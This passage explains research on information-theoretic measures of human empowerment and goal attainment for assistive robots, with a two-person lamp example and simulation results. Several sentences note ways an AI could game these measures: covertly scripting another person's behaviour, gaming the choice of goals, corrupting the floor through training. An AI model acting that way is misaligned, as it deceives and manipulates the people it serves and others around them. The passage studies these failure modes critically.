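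The floor comes from considering how well an observer could guess a person's goal from the outcome. Suppose the person has one of N equally likely goals and no outcome satisfies two of them. The observer can guess the goal that the outcome satisfied. If the person usually attains their goal, this guess is usually right, so the outcome must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result linking error rates to information, converts the success rate into a minimum number of bits.

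Suppose Ann wants the lamp either on or off, and Ben flips his switch one evening in ten. Ann then gets what she wants nine times in ten. With ζ = 1, the floor, the goal revelation, the directed information and the capacity are all 0.53 bits, so the chain is as tight as it can be.

The chain also explains why switching to goals can't make noise harmless. If Ben's flips reduce Ann's capacity to zero, the floor is also zero, and on average she can attain her goals no more often than by guessing. Any objective that rewards attainment therefore also rewards whatever restores the lost capacity, including making Ben more predictable.

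High capacity, on the other hand, doesn't guarantee attainment. Suppose Ben flips his switch every evening, but Ann believes he never does. The lamp responds perfectly to her switch, so her capacity is 1 bit, and an observer who knew Ben's habit could always infer what she wanted, but she gets the opposite every time. Ben's habit has the same effect as the rewired interface in the earlier example. An assistant that scripted Ben's behaviour without telling Ann would therefore get the maximum capacity score.

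The other cause is capacity that the person doesn't need for any goal. A person with N possible goals needs at most log₂ N bits to show which one they are pursuing, but capacity can keep growing with the number of steps and switches. This is why the board of seven useless switches scored higher than an interface on which every goal was attainable.

The measures can disagree even when neither problem is present. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was rewired. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of capacity, of which 0.497 bits revealed the person's goal, and the attainment floor guaranteed 0.274 bits. The same state scored highest on both capacity and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent.

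They also give a floor that can be estimated from records of a system in use, even when goals overlap. The estimate uses the share of occasions on which people attained their goal and the average number of goals that each outcome satisfied. If there are four possible goals, people attain theirs 80 per cent of the time, and each outcome satisfies one goal on average, then outcomes carry at least 0.96 bits of information about what people wanted. The success rate has to be reported alongside the floor, because in this example the floor would still be 0.42 bits if people never got what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor only for monitoring, since training a system on it would corrupt the measure.

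All these results concern one human and one robot. A modeller can include Ben by averaging his behaviour into the environment, as in the lamp calculation, but the model then gives Ben no goals of his own, and the chain can't measure what he loses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the single-human chain as the base case for a theory of several people with private goals and shared outcomes. They don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective on its own, and they note that a robot maximising attainment could game the choice of goals.
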